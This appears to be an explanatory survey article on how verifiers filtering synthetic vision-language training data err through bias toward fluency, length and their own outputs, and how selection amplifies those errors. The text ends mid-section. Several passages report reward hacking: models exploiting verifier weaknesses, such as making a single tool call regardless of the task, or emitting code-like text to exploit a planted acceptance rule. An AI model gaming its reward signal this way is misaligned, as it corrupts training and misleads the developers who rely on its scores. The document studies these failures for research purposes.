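# Verifier bias and reward exploitation in the filtering of synthetic vision-language training data

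## What does a verifier do in a pipeline that generates training data?

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text and produces text. It can describe a photograph, answer a question about a chart or read a receipt. Training one takes a very large number of images paired with matching text, which is slow and expensive for people to write. Developers therefore have existing models write the captions, questions, answers and reasoning steps, and sometimes make the images as well. Much of this synthetic data is good, but some of it is wrong even though it reads fluently and confidently, and people can't check a million samples by hand. So developers use another model, the verifier, to judge which samples are good.

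Verifiers also make mistakes. Verifier bias is the systematic part of their error, where they score samples higher or lower because of a feature other than correctness, such as length or polish. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is a rise in the verifier's score caused by its errors rather than by better samples.

### One image, from generator to training set

For example, the generator, the model that produces samples, might receive a photograph of a kitchen table with two mugs and an open laptop. It writes two captions, one that mentions the mugs and the laptop and another that adds a plate of biscuits. It also writes two question-answer pairs, one about the number of mugs and one about the make of the laptop, whose logo is out of view. These four texts are candidates. The image supports the first caption and the answer about the mugs. The other two candidates are unsupported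 because nothing in the image confirms the biscuits or the laptop's make. A good verifier accepts the two supported candidates and rejects the rest.

Training can use accepted samples in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the accepted text when given the image and the question. A preference pair holds two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the verifier continues to run during training. The model writes new answers, the verifier scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

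The survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint of June 2026 without peer review, puts the pipeline into three lines:

C = G(S₀, E, P)

D_S = V(C)

D_train = I(D_H, D_S)

The generator G takes the seed material S₀ (here the photograph), outside tools E, and prompts and format rules P, and produces the candidate pool C. The curation operator V reduces C to the accepted synthetic data D_S. An integration step I then mixes D_S with human-origin data D_H and sets the format, proportions, schedule and training objective. V can include ranking, critique, repair and simple rules; the verifier is its learned or model-based part, which accepts, rejects, scores or ranks candidates. If V misses a generator's mistake, the model trained on the data learns to imitate it.

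*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows that Alibaba, a large developer, relied heavily on V to select training data for a family of VLMs. For a fine-tuning set of about 1.2 million samples, the developers used Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation of the family, to discard queries that could not be readily verified. Rules then removed repetitive, incomplete or badly formatted responses, and reward models derived from Qwen2.5-VL scored the rest for correctness, completeness, clarity, helpfulness and use of the visual information.

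### What each kind of verifier computes

The kind of verifier that needs the least compute is an image-text similarity score. CLIP, the usual choice, has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It needs no human-written reference caption, so it is useful for removing obvious mismatches from a large pool. But it rates the caption as a whole without checking individual claims, so one false detail may barely change the score.

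A reward model also outputs one number, which it learns from comparisons. Annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, says that output a beats output b with probability σ(f(T, a) − f(T, b)), where f is the score, T the prompt and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

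L = −E[log σ(f(T, a) − f(T, b))]

averaged over pairs in which annotators preferred a. Equal scores give a a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69; a lead of two points gives 88% and a loss of 0.13. Only differences within one prompt enter this loss. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Nor does the loss require the winner to be correct: two wrong captions still produce one.

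Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained such a model to score generated images against their text prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The model combines image and text features from BLIP, an earlier vision-language network, and a small additional network turns them into a score. On comparisons held out from training, it agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, against 54.8% for the CLIP score and 50% for random guessing. Researchers agreed with one another on only about 71% of comparisons, which leaves little room for a model to agree with human choices more often.

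A judge is a VLM that gives its verdict in text, usually under a rubric. *JanusCoder* (2025), which generates code together with its visual output, used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to check whether the instruction, code and rendered picture matched and to rate each sample from 1 to 5. It kept visual editing samples only if they scored at least 3 on the key dimensions, including task completion and visual clarity. The rubric can be as simple as a yes or no, as in *VisionFoundry* (2026). Some pipelines use a judge that never sees the picture. *Text-VQA Aug* (2025) uses the same language model to write question-answer pairs and to mark them Right or Wrong from a description of the image, so an error in the description can pass through both steps unnoticed.

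The remaining kind is a trained quality classifier, a model fitted to labels of good and bad data. UniFilter, for instance, is trained on partly synthetic quality labels. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) uses GPT-5 to assess a sample of synthetic captions, trains a small VLM on those assessments, and scores the whole set with the small model. It then drops a fixed percentage of the captions, starting with the lowest scores. This rule is convenient, but it sets the number of rejections before anyone knows how many captions are faulty. If 40% of the captions are faulty and the rule removes 20%, at least half the faulty ones stay.

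### Preference pairs from two reward models

*Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) built a whole preference dataset on reward-model scores. GPT-4 wrote image prompts on ten topics, and Stable Diffusion generated four images per prompt, each at a different guidance scale (a setting for how closely the image follows the prompt). The reward model, ImageReward, scored the four images, and the pipeline kept the one with the highest score. For a prompt about an elderly couple feeding ducks, the kept image scored 2.23, while one in which the couple seemed to stand in the water scored −0.18.

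GPT-4o then wrote a question from the original prompt, and open VLMs supplied four answers. A second reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. ArmoRM's scoring formula takes only the response as input, not the image.

The pairs were used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces f with β log(π/π_ref). Here π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of that model, and β is a constant. Training on about 9,000 pairs lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, from 51.0% to 25.0% on MMHal-Bench. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 66.8% to 40.7%, but the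 share of invented objects among all objects mentioned rose from 12.7% to 24.8%. Figures that come from both synthetic multimodal data and a trained model are rare, but these measure the whole pipeline, so they cannot isolate the verifiers' contribution.

ImageReward and CLIP picked the same best image for 36.8% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected if each had picked independently among four images. Wijaya and colleagues interpret this as substantial overlap, but for most prompts, switching verifiers would have put a different image into the training set.

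### False acceptance and false rejection

For a verifier that accepts or rejects, four things can happen to a candidate:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Valid candidate | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Faulty candidate | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty candidates that the verifier accepts, computed from the bottom row alone. The false rejection rate is the share of valid candidates that it rejects, computed from the top row. Measuring either rate requires an oracle, which is a more trustworthy standard such as human labels or a much stronger model.

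Verifiers differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning for language models, mostly on text. In one of these studies, a language model checking competition mathematics accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another, with a different test set, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

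Suppose both sets of rates held for a pool of 1,000 candidates, half of them faulty. The first verifier would accept 419 valid and 168 faulty samples, so 29% of the resulting dataset would be faulty. AceMath would accept 304 valid and 10 faulty samples, making its dataset about 3% faulty, but it would reject 196 valid samples. Gupta and Joshi summarise a verifier with Youden's index, which is one minus both error rates. The index is 0.50 for the first verifier and 0.59 for AceMath, so it reflects little of the difference between the two datasets. The share of faulty samples in the dataset also depends on the generator, since the same verifier will accept more faulty samples if the pool contains more of them.

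### Why bias matters more than random error

Error rates don't show which candidates the verifier gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected and every incorrect answer has the same chance of being accepted. Errors are systematic if those chances depend on the question or the answer's content.

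If the verifier in the kitchen-table example has a false acceptance rate of 30% and its errors are random, it accepts three in ten faulty captions of every kind. These dilute the dataset with mistakes in the same mix that the generator made, so the dataset inherits the generator's biases but gains none from the verifier. The same 30% could instead consist of captions that name things kitchens usually contain. The verifier would then accept biscuits, kettles and spoons whether or not they were in the picture, but always reject a caption that wrongly named a giraffe. Over many thousands of photographs, the accepted errors would teach a model to name what kitchens usually contain. False rejections work the same way. Random ones shrink the dataset, and generating more samples makes up the loss, but a verifier that always rejects some kind of valid sample will reject the new ones too.

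Verifiers make more errors on some types of prompt than on others. *DPOK* (2023), a paper on training image generators by reinforcement learning, compared judgments from the verifier ImageReward with human labels. They agreed 86% of the time for prompts about colour and 74% for prompts about the number of objects. A pipeline that selects images by ImageReward score would probably let through more miscounts than wrong colours. The test covered only the verifier's judgments and did not include training a VLM on the selected images.

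The cleanest evidence of how verifier errors affect training comes from text-only experiments. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models by reinforcement learning on decimal arithmetic and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but left final performance about the same. When the verifier instead accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and their true accuracy fell to nearly zero. When it rejected correct answers in one format, the models learned to avoid that format, so the errors only delayed learning.

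Random error also does harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping the verdict on 10% of individual samples lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to find the verifier's weak spot, whereas a fixed pool of captions doesn't adapt to the verifier. So for one-off filtering, the case that bias is harmful rests more on the argument from composition than on these experiments.

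### What a biased verifier does to a dataset

*Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* draws on other groups' studies to trace how a verifier's biased verdicts affect training. It groups the verifier and reward risks into three failures.

One risk is that a verifier accepts unsupported content. Judges may favour fluent explanations and give too little weight to the image, the exact wording of text in it, numbers or the order of events. The survey warns in particular against treating a filter's score as evidence of correctness.

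Once a verifier's score becomes a training target, a model can also exploit the verifier's errors to raise its score. The Qwen3-VL developers saw this in early experiments on models that use image tools. Rewards for a correct answer and for coherent reasoning led the models to make a single tool call regardless of the task, so the developers added a reward for making an appropriate number of calls.

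Finally, a verifier can distort the mix of data that survives filtering. If it prefers familiar layouts and easily checked answers, it can raise average quality while narrowing the dataset, and repeated use of the same verifier strengthens this tendency. *Instruction Mining From Images* (Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pipeline where filtering may have had this effect. The team sampled 5,000 images from each source collection, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write instructions and responses, scored these with a reward model built on the language model DeBERTa-v3, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring samples with scores above zero. Three collections of everyday visual questions supplied 40% of the final dataset, while the chart collections ChartQA and DVQA supplied only 185 and 52 samples. Kasoura and colleagues suggest that the generator wrote worse instructions for complex images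 and the reward model rightly rejected them. The counts would also fit a reward model that scored text about charts lower whether or not it was correct.

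## Why do verifiers accept fluent text that the image does not support?

Whether an answer is correct depends on both the question and the image. "Two mugs" can be correct for one photograph of a kitchen table and wrong for another. But a verifier learns to use the image only if its training data makes that necessary. If the rejected answers also tend to be shorter, vaguer or differently worded, the verifier can predict the labels almost as well from the wording as from the image. Wording is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that gives the right verdict in the training data but not in general.

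The Bradley-Terry loss makes it hard for a reward model to unlearn the shortcut of scoring answers by their wording. The loss scales each preference pair's gradient by 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's lead in score. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal. If the wording alone gives the preferred answer a three-point lead, the factor drops to about 0.05, and the model learns little more about the image from that pair.

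A judge's instructions can bias it toward fluent text even if it was never trained on preference pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) points out that common judging prompts ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Only accuracy requires the image, so a fluent, detailed falsehood may do well on the other four.

### Reward models that hardly need the image

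Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much reward models rely on text. They replaced the word-prediction layer of InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, with one that outputs a single score, and trained a separate copy on each of three preference datasets. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training instructions with four model responses each, and GPT-4V supplied the preferences. POVID has about 16,000, and its developers made the rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones. RLHF-V has about 5,000, with human corrections of errors in model responses. All three favour faithful and helpful answers about images, so a reward model that had learned to check answers against the image should do reasonably well on all of them.

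The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from their own dataset but 68.1% on the other two datasets. The POVID model made no mistakes on its own test pairs and did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The size of the training set explains little of this drop. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

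Reward models trained and tested on text alone lost an average of only 1.2 points on their own datasets, and the one for POVID still reached 99.5% accuracy. So text is enough to predict nearly all the labels in these datasets. This doesn't prove that a reward model trained with images ignores them, but when Li and colleagues trained models with images and removed the images only for the test, accuracy fell by just 2.8 points.

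They defined a metric called Shortcut-Failure Degradation to test whether the same habit causes the failures on other datasets. A text-only reward model, with the same initial weights and training pairs as the ordinary one, first judges every pair in an unfamiliar test set. The metric is the ordinary model's accuracy on the pairs the text-only model gets right minus its accuracy on the rest. Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 pairs right. If the ordinary model is correct on 54 of those 60 (90%) and on 20 of the other 40 (50%), the degradation is 40 points.

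The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, and averaged 39.5. So when the text is misleading, the ordinary model is usually wrong too. The metric can't separate difficulty from reliance on text, so some of the gap may come from pairs that are hard for any model. The image-removal test doesn't have that problem, and its result also suggests heavy reliance on text.

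### Why balancing length does not remove the shortcut

Length is the best-known shortcut in preference data. The preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. A reward model that learned from RLHF-V to favour long answers would therefore apply the wrong rule to POVID.

Balancing the data for length would not fully fix the problem. When Li and colleagues removed pairs from each test set until the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one, the text-only models' accuracy dropped slightly but stayed high, so they must have been using other features of the text as well.

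POVID shows where such features come from. Its developers inserted hallucinations into standard answers, often adding description that the question hadn't asked for. In the kitchen example, the good answer might be "two mugs" and the corrupted one "two mugs beside a plate of biscuits". A reward model can get this pair right by learning that unrequested description marks the bad answer, without checking the image for biscuits. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in a POVID example, neither the text-only model nor the ordinary one still scored the correct answer higher. Used as a filter, a model like this could reject a caption for correctly mentioning the laptop and keep a short answer with the wrong count.

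The POVID shortcut penalises extra detail, whereas annotators often prefer it. Whether a verifier is biased for or against detail therefore depends on how its training pairs were made, and making them by inserting errors into good answers can replace one bias with the other.

### Reweighting with a text-only copy

Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can clean every shortcut out of a large dataset, since many are invisible even to people. Their remedy leaves the data as it is and changes how much each pair counts during training:

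1. Start two identical reward models. The main one receives the image, question and answers, and the auxiliary one receives only the text.
2. For each preference pair, compute the Bradley-Terry loss of both models. Call the main model's loss L and the text-only model's loss Lₜ.
3. Compute the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
4. Train the main model on w × L, treating w as a fixed number so that the model can't lower its loss by changing the weight. The text-only model keeps training on its own loss.
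5. Discard the text-only model when training ends. The main model then costs no more to run than an ordinary reward model.

Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.50 on each of two pairs. On the first, the text-only model has a loss of 0.05, so w is 0.09. On the second, the wording suggests the wrong answer and the text-only loss is 2.0, so w is 0.80. The second pair counts almost nine times as much as the first, and the main model can do well on it only by using the image.

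Information theory also gives an approximate formula for the weight w. Suppose the image removes a fraction ρ of the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. If each model's loss is close to the uncertainty that remains given its inputs, w is about 1/(2 − ρ). The weight is therefore about 0.5 when the image adds nothing and about 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty.

The method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also improved smaller versions of InternVL2, by 6.4 points at two billion parameters and 6.8 at four billion. But it can only put more weight on pairs that are already in the dataset, and POVID, where a text-only model gets 99.5% of test pairs right, has few pairs to upweight.

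The gain carried over to selecting synthetic answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers per question, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the pick. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended visual questions, the score without selection was 43.4. Selection by the ordinary RLHF-V reward model, which had 87% accuracy on its own test set, lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. The reward model trained on VLFeedback raised the score to 49.0 without reweighting and to 50.2 with it. Li and colleagues didn't train a VLM on the selected answers.

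### Judges given black or swapped images

For prompted judges, the broadest test of this kind is MM-JudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,804 samples built from 29 existing datasets. Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 VLMs score a response from 1 to 10, then score the same response again after the question or the image was changed. They used nine kinds of change, with about 200 samples for each. Five remove or contradict something the verdict depends on, so a reliable judge should lower its score. The other four do not affect the quality of the response.

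For the first five, Lee and colleagues measure Bias-Deviation:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over samples with y > 1

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. If a judge gives a response 9 with its real image and 3 with a black one, the sample contributes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. A second score of 8 would contribute 0.125, and a score that stays the same or rises contributes 0. A perfect judge would score close to 1. For the other four changes, Bias-Conformity is 1 minus the ratio of the size of the score change to the largest possible change, so 1 is again the best score.

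| Change to the judge's input | Desired reaction | Average across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | lower score | 0.287 |
| Question removed | lower score | 0.317 |
| Question removed and image black | lower score | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question instead of the real one | lower score | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image instead of the real one | lower score | 0.516 |
| Detailed description of the image added to the question | same score | 0.856 |
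| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | same score | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or compressed | same score | 0.835 |
| Question or keyword printed on the image | same score | 0.874 |

Judges almost always reacted when the question didn't fit the response, which they could tell from the text. When the image didn't fit, the average reaction was only about half as strong. Individual judges differed enormously:

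| Judge | Black image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 |

For a response that first scored 9, a deviation of 0.192 corresponds to a drop of about 1.5 points, and 0.082 to less than one point. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is the judge from *JanusCoder*. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a VLM fine-tuned specifically for judging, did worse on both tests than its 7-billion-parameter version (0.238 and 0.452).

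One sample pairs a financial report from a Missouri anti-hunger programme with a question that requires adding figures in a note and checking the sum against the reported total. Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge's written feedback correctly described the image as unrelated, but dismissed the mismatch and assessed only whether the response was internally consistent.

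A low value on the black-image test shows that a judge gives credit for claims it cannot confirm. It doesn't give the judge's false acceptance rate, because the response may be correct for the original photograph, which the judge would have in a real pipeline. The swapped-image test comes closer to measuring that rate. A response about a financial report is unsupported by a picture of elephants, so a high score there is a false acceptance, though a crude one. A generated caption is more likely to get one detail wrong than to describe a different scene, and the test doesn't measure whether a judge would detect that kind of error. The effect on a dataset also depends on the cut-off. A drop from 9 to 6 is a deviation of only 0.375, but it would remove the sample from a pipeline that keeps scores of 7 and above.

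Some of the high scores might come from forcing judges to give a number when no sensible one exists. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges and let them answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 8.8% of the black images and 4.0% of the swapped ones, and on the rest its deviation was still only 0.123 and 0.214. Telling GPT-5 mini to inspect the question, image and response in turn before scoring helped more. Its deviation rose from 0.111 to 0.372 on black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 on swapped ones, though its scores also became a little less stable under harmless changes. The size of the effect varied between judges, so developers would have to run such tests on the verifier and prompt they use.

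### Preference for detail and length

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that VLM judges share some biases with text-only judges. According to Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues examined preferences for longer answers, for particular answer positions and for a judge's own output when they introduced the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge that year. Lee and colleagues found that length still affects judgments when they added filler sentences to 200 responses, without changing the content, and asked five judges to choose between the original and padded versions. The judges were even less reliable on this test than when the two answers swapped positions, and some strongly favoured the padded version.

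But longer answers usually contain more information, so a preference for length may partly be a preference for detail. To separate the two, Zou and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then measured how often judges agreed with the human choice when people had preferred the more informative answer and when they had preferred the less informative one.

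On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time on the first group and 26.3% on the second, an informativeness gap of 59.0 points. Its overall accuracy was still 66.5% because the second group made up only 32% of the pairs; with equal numbers of both, it would be about 56%. The corresponding gap for length was 32.9 points. When Zou and colleagues restricted the benchmark to pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap shrank only to 44.6 points, so length did not explain most of it. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for reward models.

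Removing the image made almost no difference to overall accuracy. GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it, and none of the six judges tested gained more than about four points from the image. Accuracy here means agreement with the human choice. People may sometimes prefer a shorter reply because it is clearer, and in those cases a judge that picks the more informative answer hasn't accepted anything false.

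In other cases, a judge accepts an unsupported answer even though it can read the image well enough to reject it. One question asks for the name of a park. The first answer is that the image doesn't show the name, and the second gives a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer. Yet when Zou and colleagues put the question to the same model directly, it answered that the name couldn't be determined from the image.

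One fix is to have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference. With GPT-4o, this raised agreement on the harder group from 26.3% to 31.8% but lowered it on the easier group from 85.3% to 80.7%, because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out. BIRCH, the method Zou and colleagues propose, has the judge correct both candidate answers against the image, merge the corrected versions and compare the originals with the result. Agreement rose to 90.1% on the easier group and 45.3% on the harder one, where the judge still chose the wrong answer, by the human standard, in more than half of the pairs. BIRCH also took roughly twice as long to run.

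### Explanations that lower the bar for acceptance

Several of the judges in these experiments now have successors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only whether the answer came with an explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the answers and the explanations, so the material is synthetic, as in a data pipeline. The main test has 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about medical images, charts and scenes that tend to provoke hallucinations.

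The results are converted to the false acceptance and false rejection rates defined earlier, in per cent. "Explained" means that the answer came with an ordinary justification.

| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, explained | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 judges | 57.6 | 70.3 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 72.9 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
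| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2 | 74.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5 | 32.3 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 61.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |

Explanations made judges accept more wrong answers and more correct ones. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to test whether judges become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or lower their threshold for accepting any answer. They found a clear shift in the threshold and no clear change in the ability to tell answers apart. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, half of them faulty, the average judge would accept 288 faulty answers without explanations and about 352 with them. The faulty share of accepted answers would rise only from 43% to 45%, because the judge would also accept more valid answers.

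The effect of explanations on judges matters more when only some candidates include one. The average judge accepted wrong answers with an explanation 70.3% of the time and correct answers without one 76.7% of the time, a difference of only 6.4 percentage points. Explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Cai and colleagues kept the answer and explanation separate, and by 0.20 to 0.23 when they merged the two into one continuous response, as in a typical reasoning trace.

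An explanation made judges more lenient only when it supported the particular answer. Generic filler written as an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 rhetorical techniques, but these worked no better than a plain justification, reducing the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points on average, compared with 12.7. So a generator can get a wrong answer past a judge without having learned any tricks, although one trained on the judge's scores could go further and invent visual evidence.

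The false acceptance rates are high partly because the questions are hard. On a set of 70 easier questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that had no explanation and 77% of those that had a persuasive one. Two judges in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers when they came with explanations, though Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. The judges also use the image to some extent. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of them blank images instead, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. This effect is stronger than the one Zou and colleagues found, possibly because the judges here marked a single answer as right or wrong, with no second answer to compare it with.

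Marks on the image can also mislead a judge. In a further test, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named, even when the answer was wrong. Judges accepted 27.0% of wrong answers with no explanation, 42.5% with an explanation, and 49.7% with both an explanation and a box. The box shows that the object exists, but not that it answers the question. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Hwang and colleagues tested boxes, printed keywords, beauty filters and changes in brightness on judges that rate generated images.

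### Preference for a judge's own output

Text can also score well because it resembles what the judge would have written. A model generates words it considers probable, and it will consider them probable again when it acts as the judge. Earlier work found that text-only judges overrate probable text, and Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, expected the same of VLMs. A judge would then be most lenient towards the mistakes it tends to make itself.

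A judge that scores its own captions above others' isn't necessarily biased, because its captions may be better. To separate bias from quality, Koyama and colleagues had 12 VLMs each caption the same 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored every caption, both with and without human-written captions as a reference, giving about 1.3 million scores. They averaged these into a table with one row per caption writer and one column per judge. They first rescaled each column to the same mean and spread to remove differences between strict and lenient judges, then did the same for each row to remove differences between good and bad writers. After these adjustments, a model's score for its own captions measures how far it rates them above the other judges' ratings.

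All 12 models came out above zero, with and without reference captions, while only about half would by chance. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value when references were available, at 3.02 out of a possible 3.3 or so with 12 judges. It rated its own captions far higher than the others did, relative to how much the others disagreed among themselves. If the others nearly agreed, the difference in points could still be small, so these values can't be turned into a false acceptance rate. Raw scores give some idea of the size of the difference. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

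Lee and colleagues found a similar tendency in MM-JudgeBias, where judges gave higher scores to their own responses. The comparison covers only three models and, unlike that of Koyama and colleagues, doesn't correct for quality.

Pipelines in which one model both writes and marks the answers, such as *Text-VQA Aug*, are the most exposed to this bias. Using a different model as the verifier may not be enough if the two are related. Koyama and colleagues report that models within some families also favour one another, as LLaVA-1.5 did with captions from other LLaVA models. They suggest that shared components and overlapping training data are responsible, but didn't isolate either cause. Researchers studying text-only judges call a similar effect preference leakage, where a judge favours a generator because the two models resemble each other. In Koyama and colleagues' captioning test, combining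 scores from several VLMs reduced the bias without reducing agreement with human judgments.

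## How does selection concentrate a verifier's mistakes?

A verifier that is lenient towards fluent falsehoods lets some of them into the dataset. Because it rejects other kinds of mistake more often, fluent falsehoods also make up a larger share of the mistakes after filtering than before. This happens even without reinforcement learning or any attempt to fool the verifier, as an example with invented numbers shows.

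### Filtering 1,000 captions

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 captions and the verifier judges them partly by how well they read.

| Kind of caption | Written | Acceptance rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| Fluent but unsupported | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Clumsy and unsupported | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 75% | 750 |

Of the 750 accepted captions, 120 (16%) are wrong, compared with 30% of the pool, so the filter nearly halved the error rate. But fluent captions make up two-thirds of the wrong captions that passed, up from a third of the wrong captions in the pool.

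Now suppose the developers fine-tune the generator on the accepted captions. It learns to write fluently but gets no better at reading images, so it still writes 300 unsupported captions per 1,000, but now they are all fluent. The same verifier accepts 240 of these and 630 of the 700 supported captions, so 27.6% of the accepted captions are wrong, compared with 30% of the unfiltered pool. The pass rate has risen from 75% to 87%, which looks like progress to anyone who sees only the verdicts. The verifier hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate has doubled from 40% to 80% because the generator now makes only the kind of mistake that the verifier tends to miss.

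This outcome depends on the generator learning only style. If it reproduced the mix of accepted captions exactly, only 16% of its new captions would be unsupported, and the next filtered set would be 11.3% wrong. If all its unsupported captions became fluent, the share of supported captions would have to rise from 70% to about 82% to keep the filtered set at 16% wrong.

There is little direct evidence on which case is more realistic. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, ran one such round with a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B. They sampled several answers per prompt, paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, and trained the VLM on these pairs with DPO. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Training on randomly labelled pairs also lowered it, to 41.2%, and training on the reward model's pairs made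 captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for invented objects. The round did no visible harm, but the results don't establish that the reward model's choices helped.

### Best-of-n selection with a noisy score

A filter applies the same cut-off however many candidates there are. Best-of-n selection generates n candidates for one input and keeps the one with the highest score, so the winning score rises with n. A simple model of what this does writes the score S as true quality Q plus error E:

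S = Q + E

Suppose that Q and E are independent across candidates and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A randomly chosen candidate has an expected error of zero, but the top-scoring candidate's expected error is positive, because a high score suggests both good quality and an error in the candidate's favor. The highest of 16 normal values lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the score S has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner scores about 2.5 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of S, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.25, is true quality and the other half is error.

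Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both means at zero, it is

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The table applies the rule to other values of n. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements of a real verifier.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect verifier |
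|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More selection always improves quality in this model, but the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this effect the winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating what the item is worth.

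### Errors that can remove the gain

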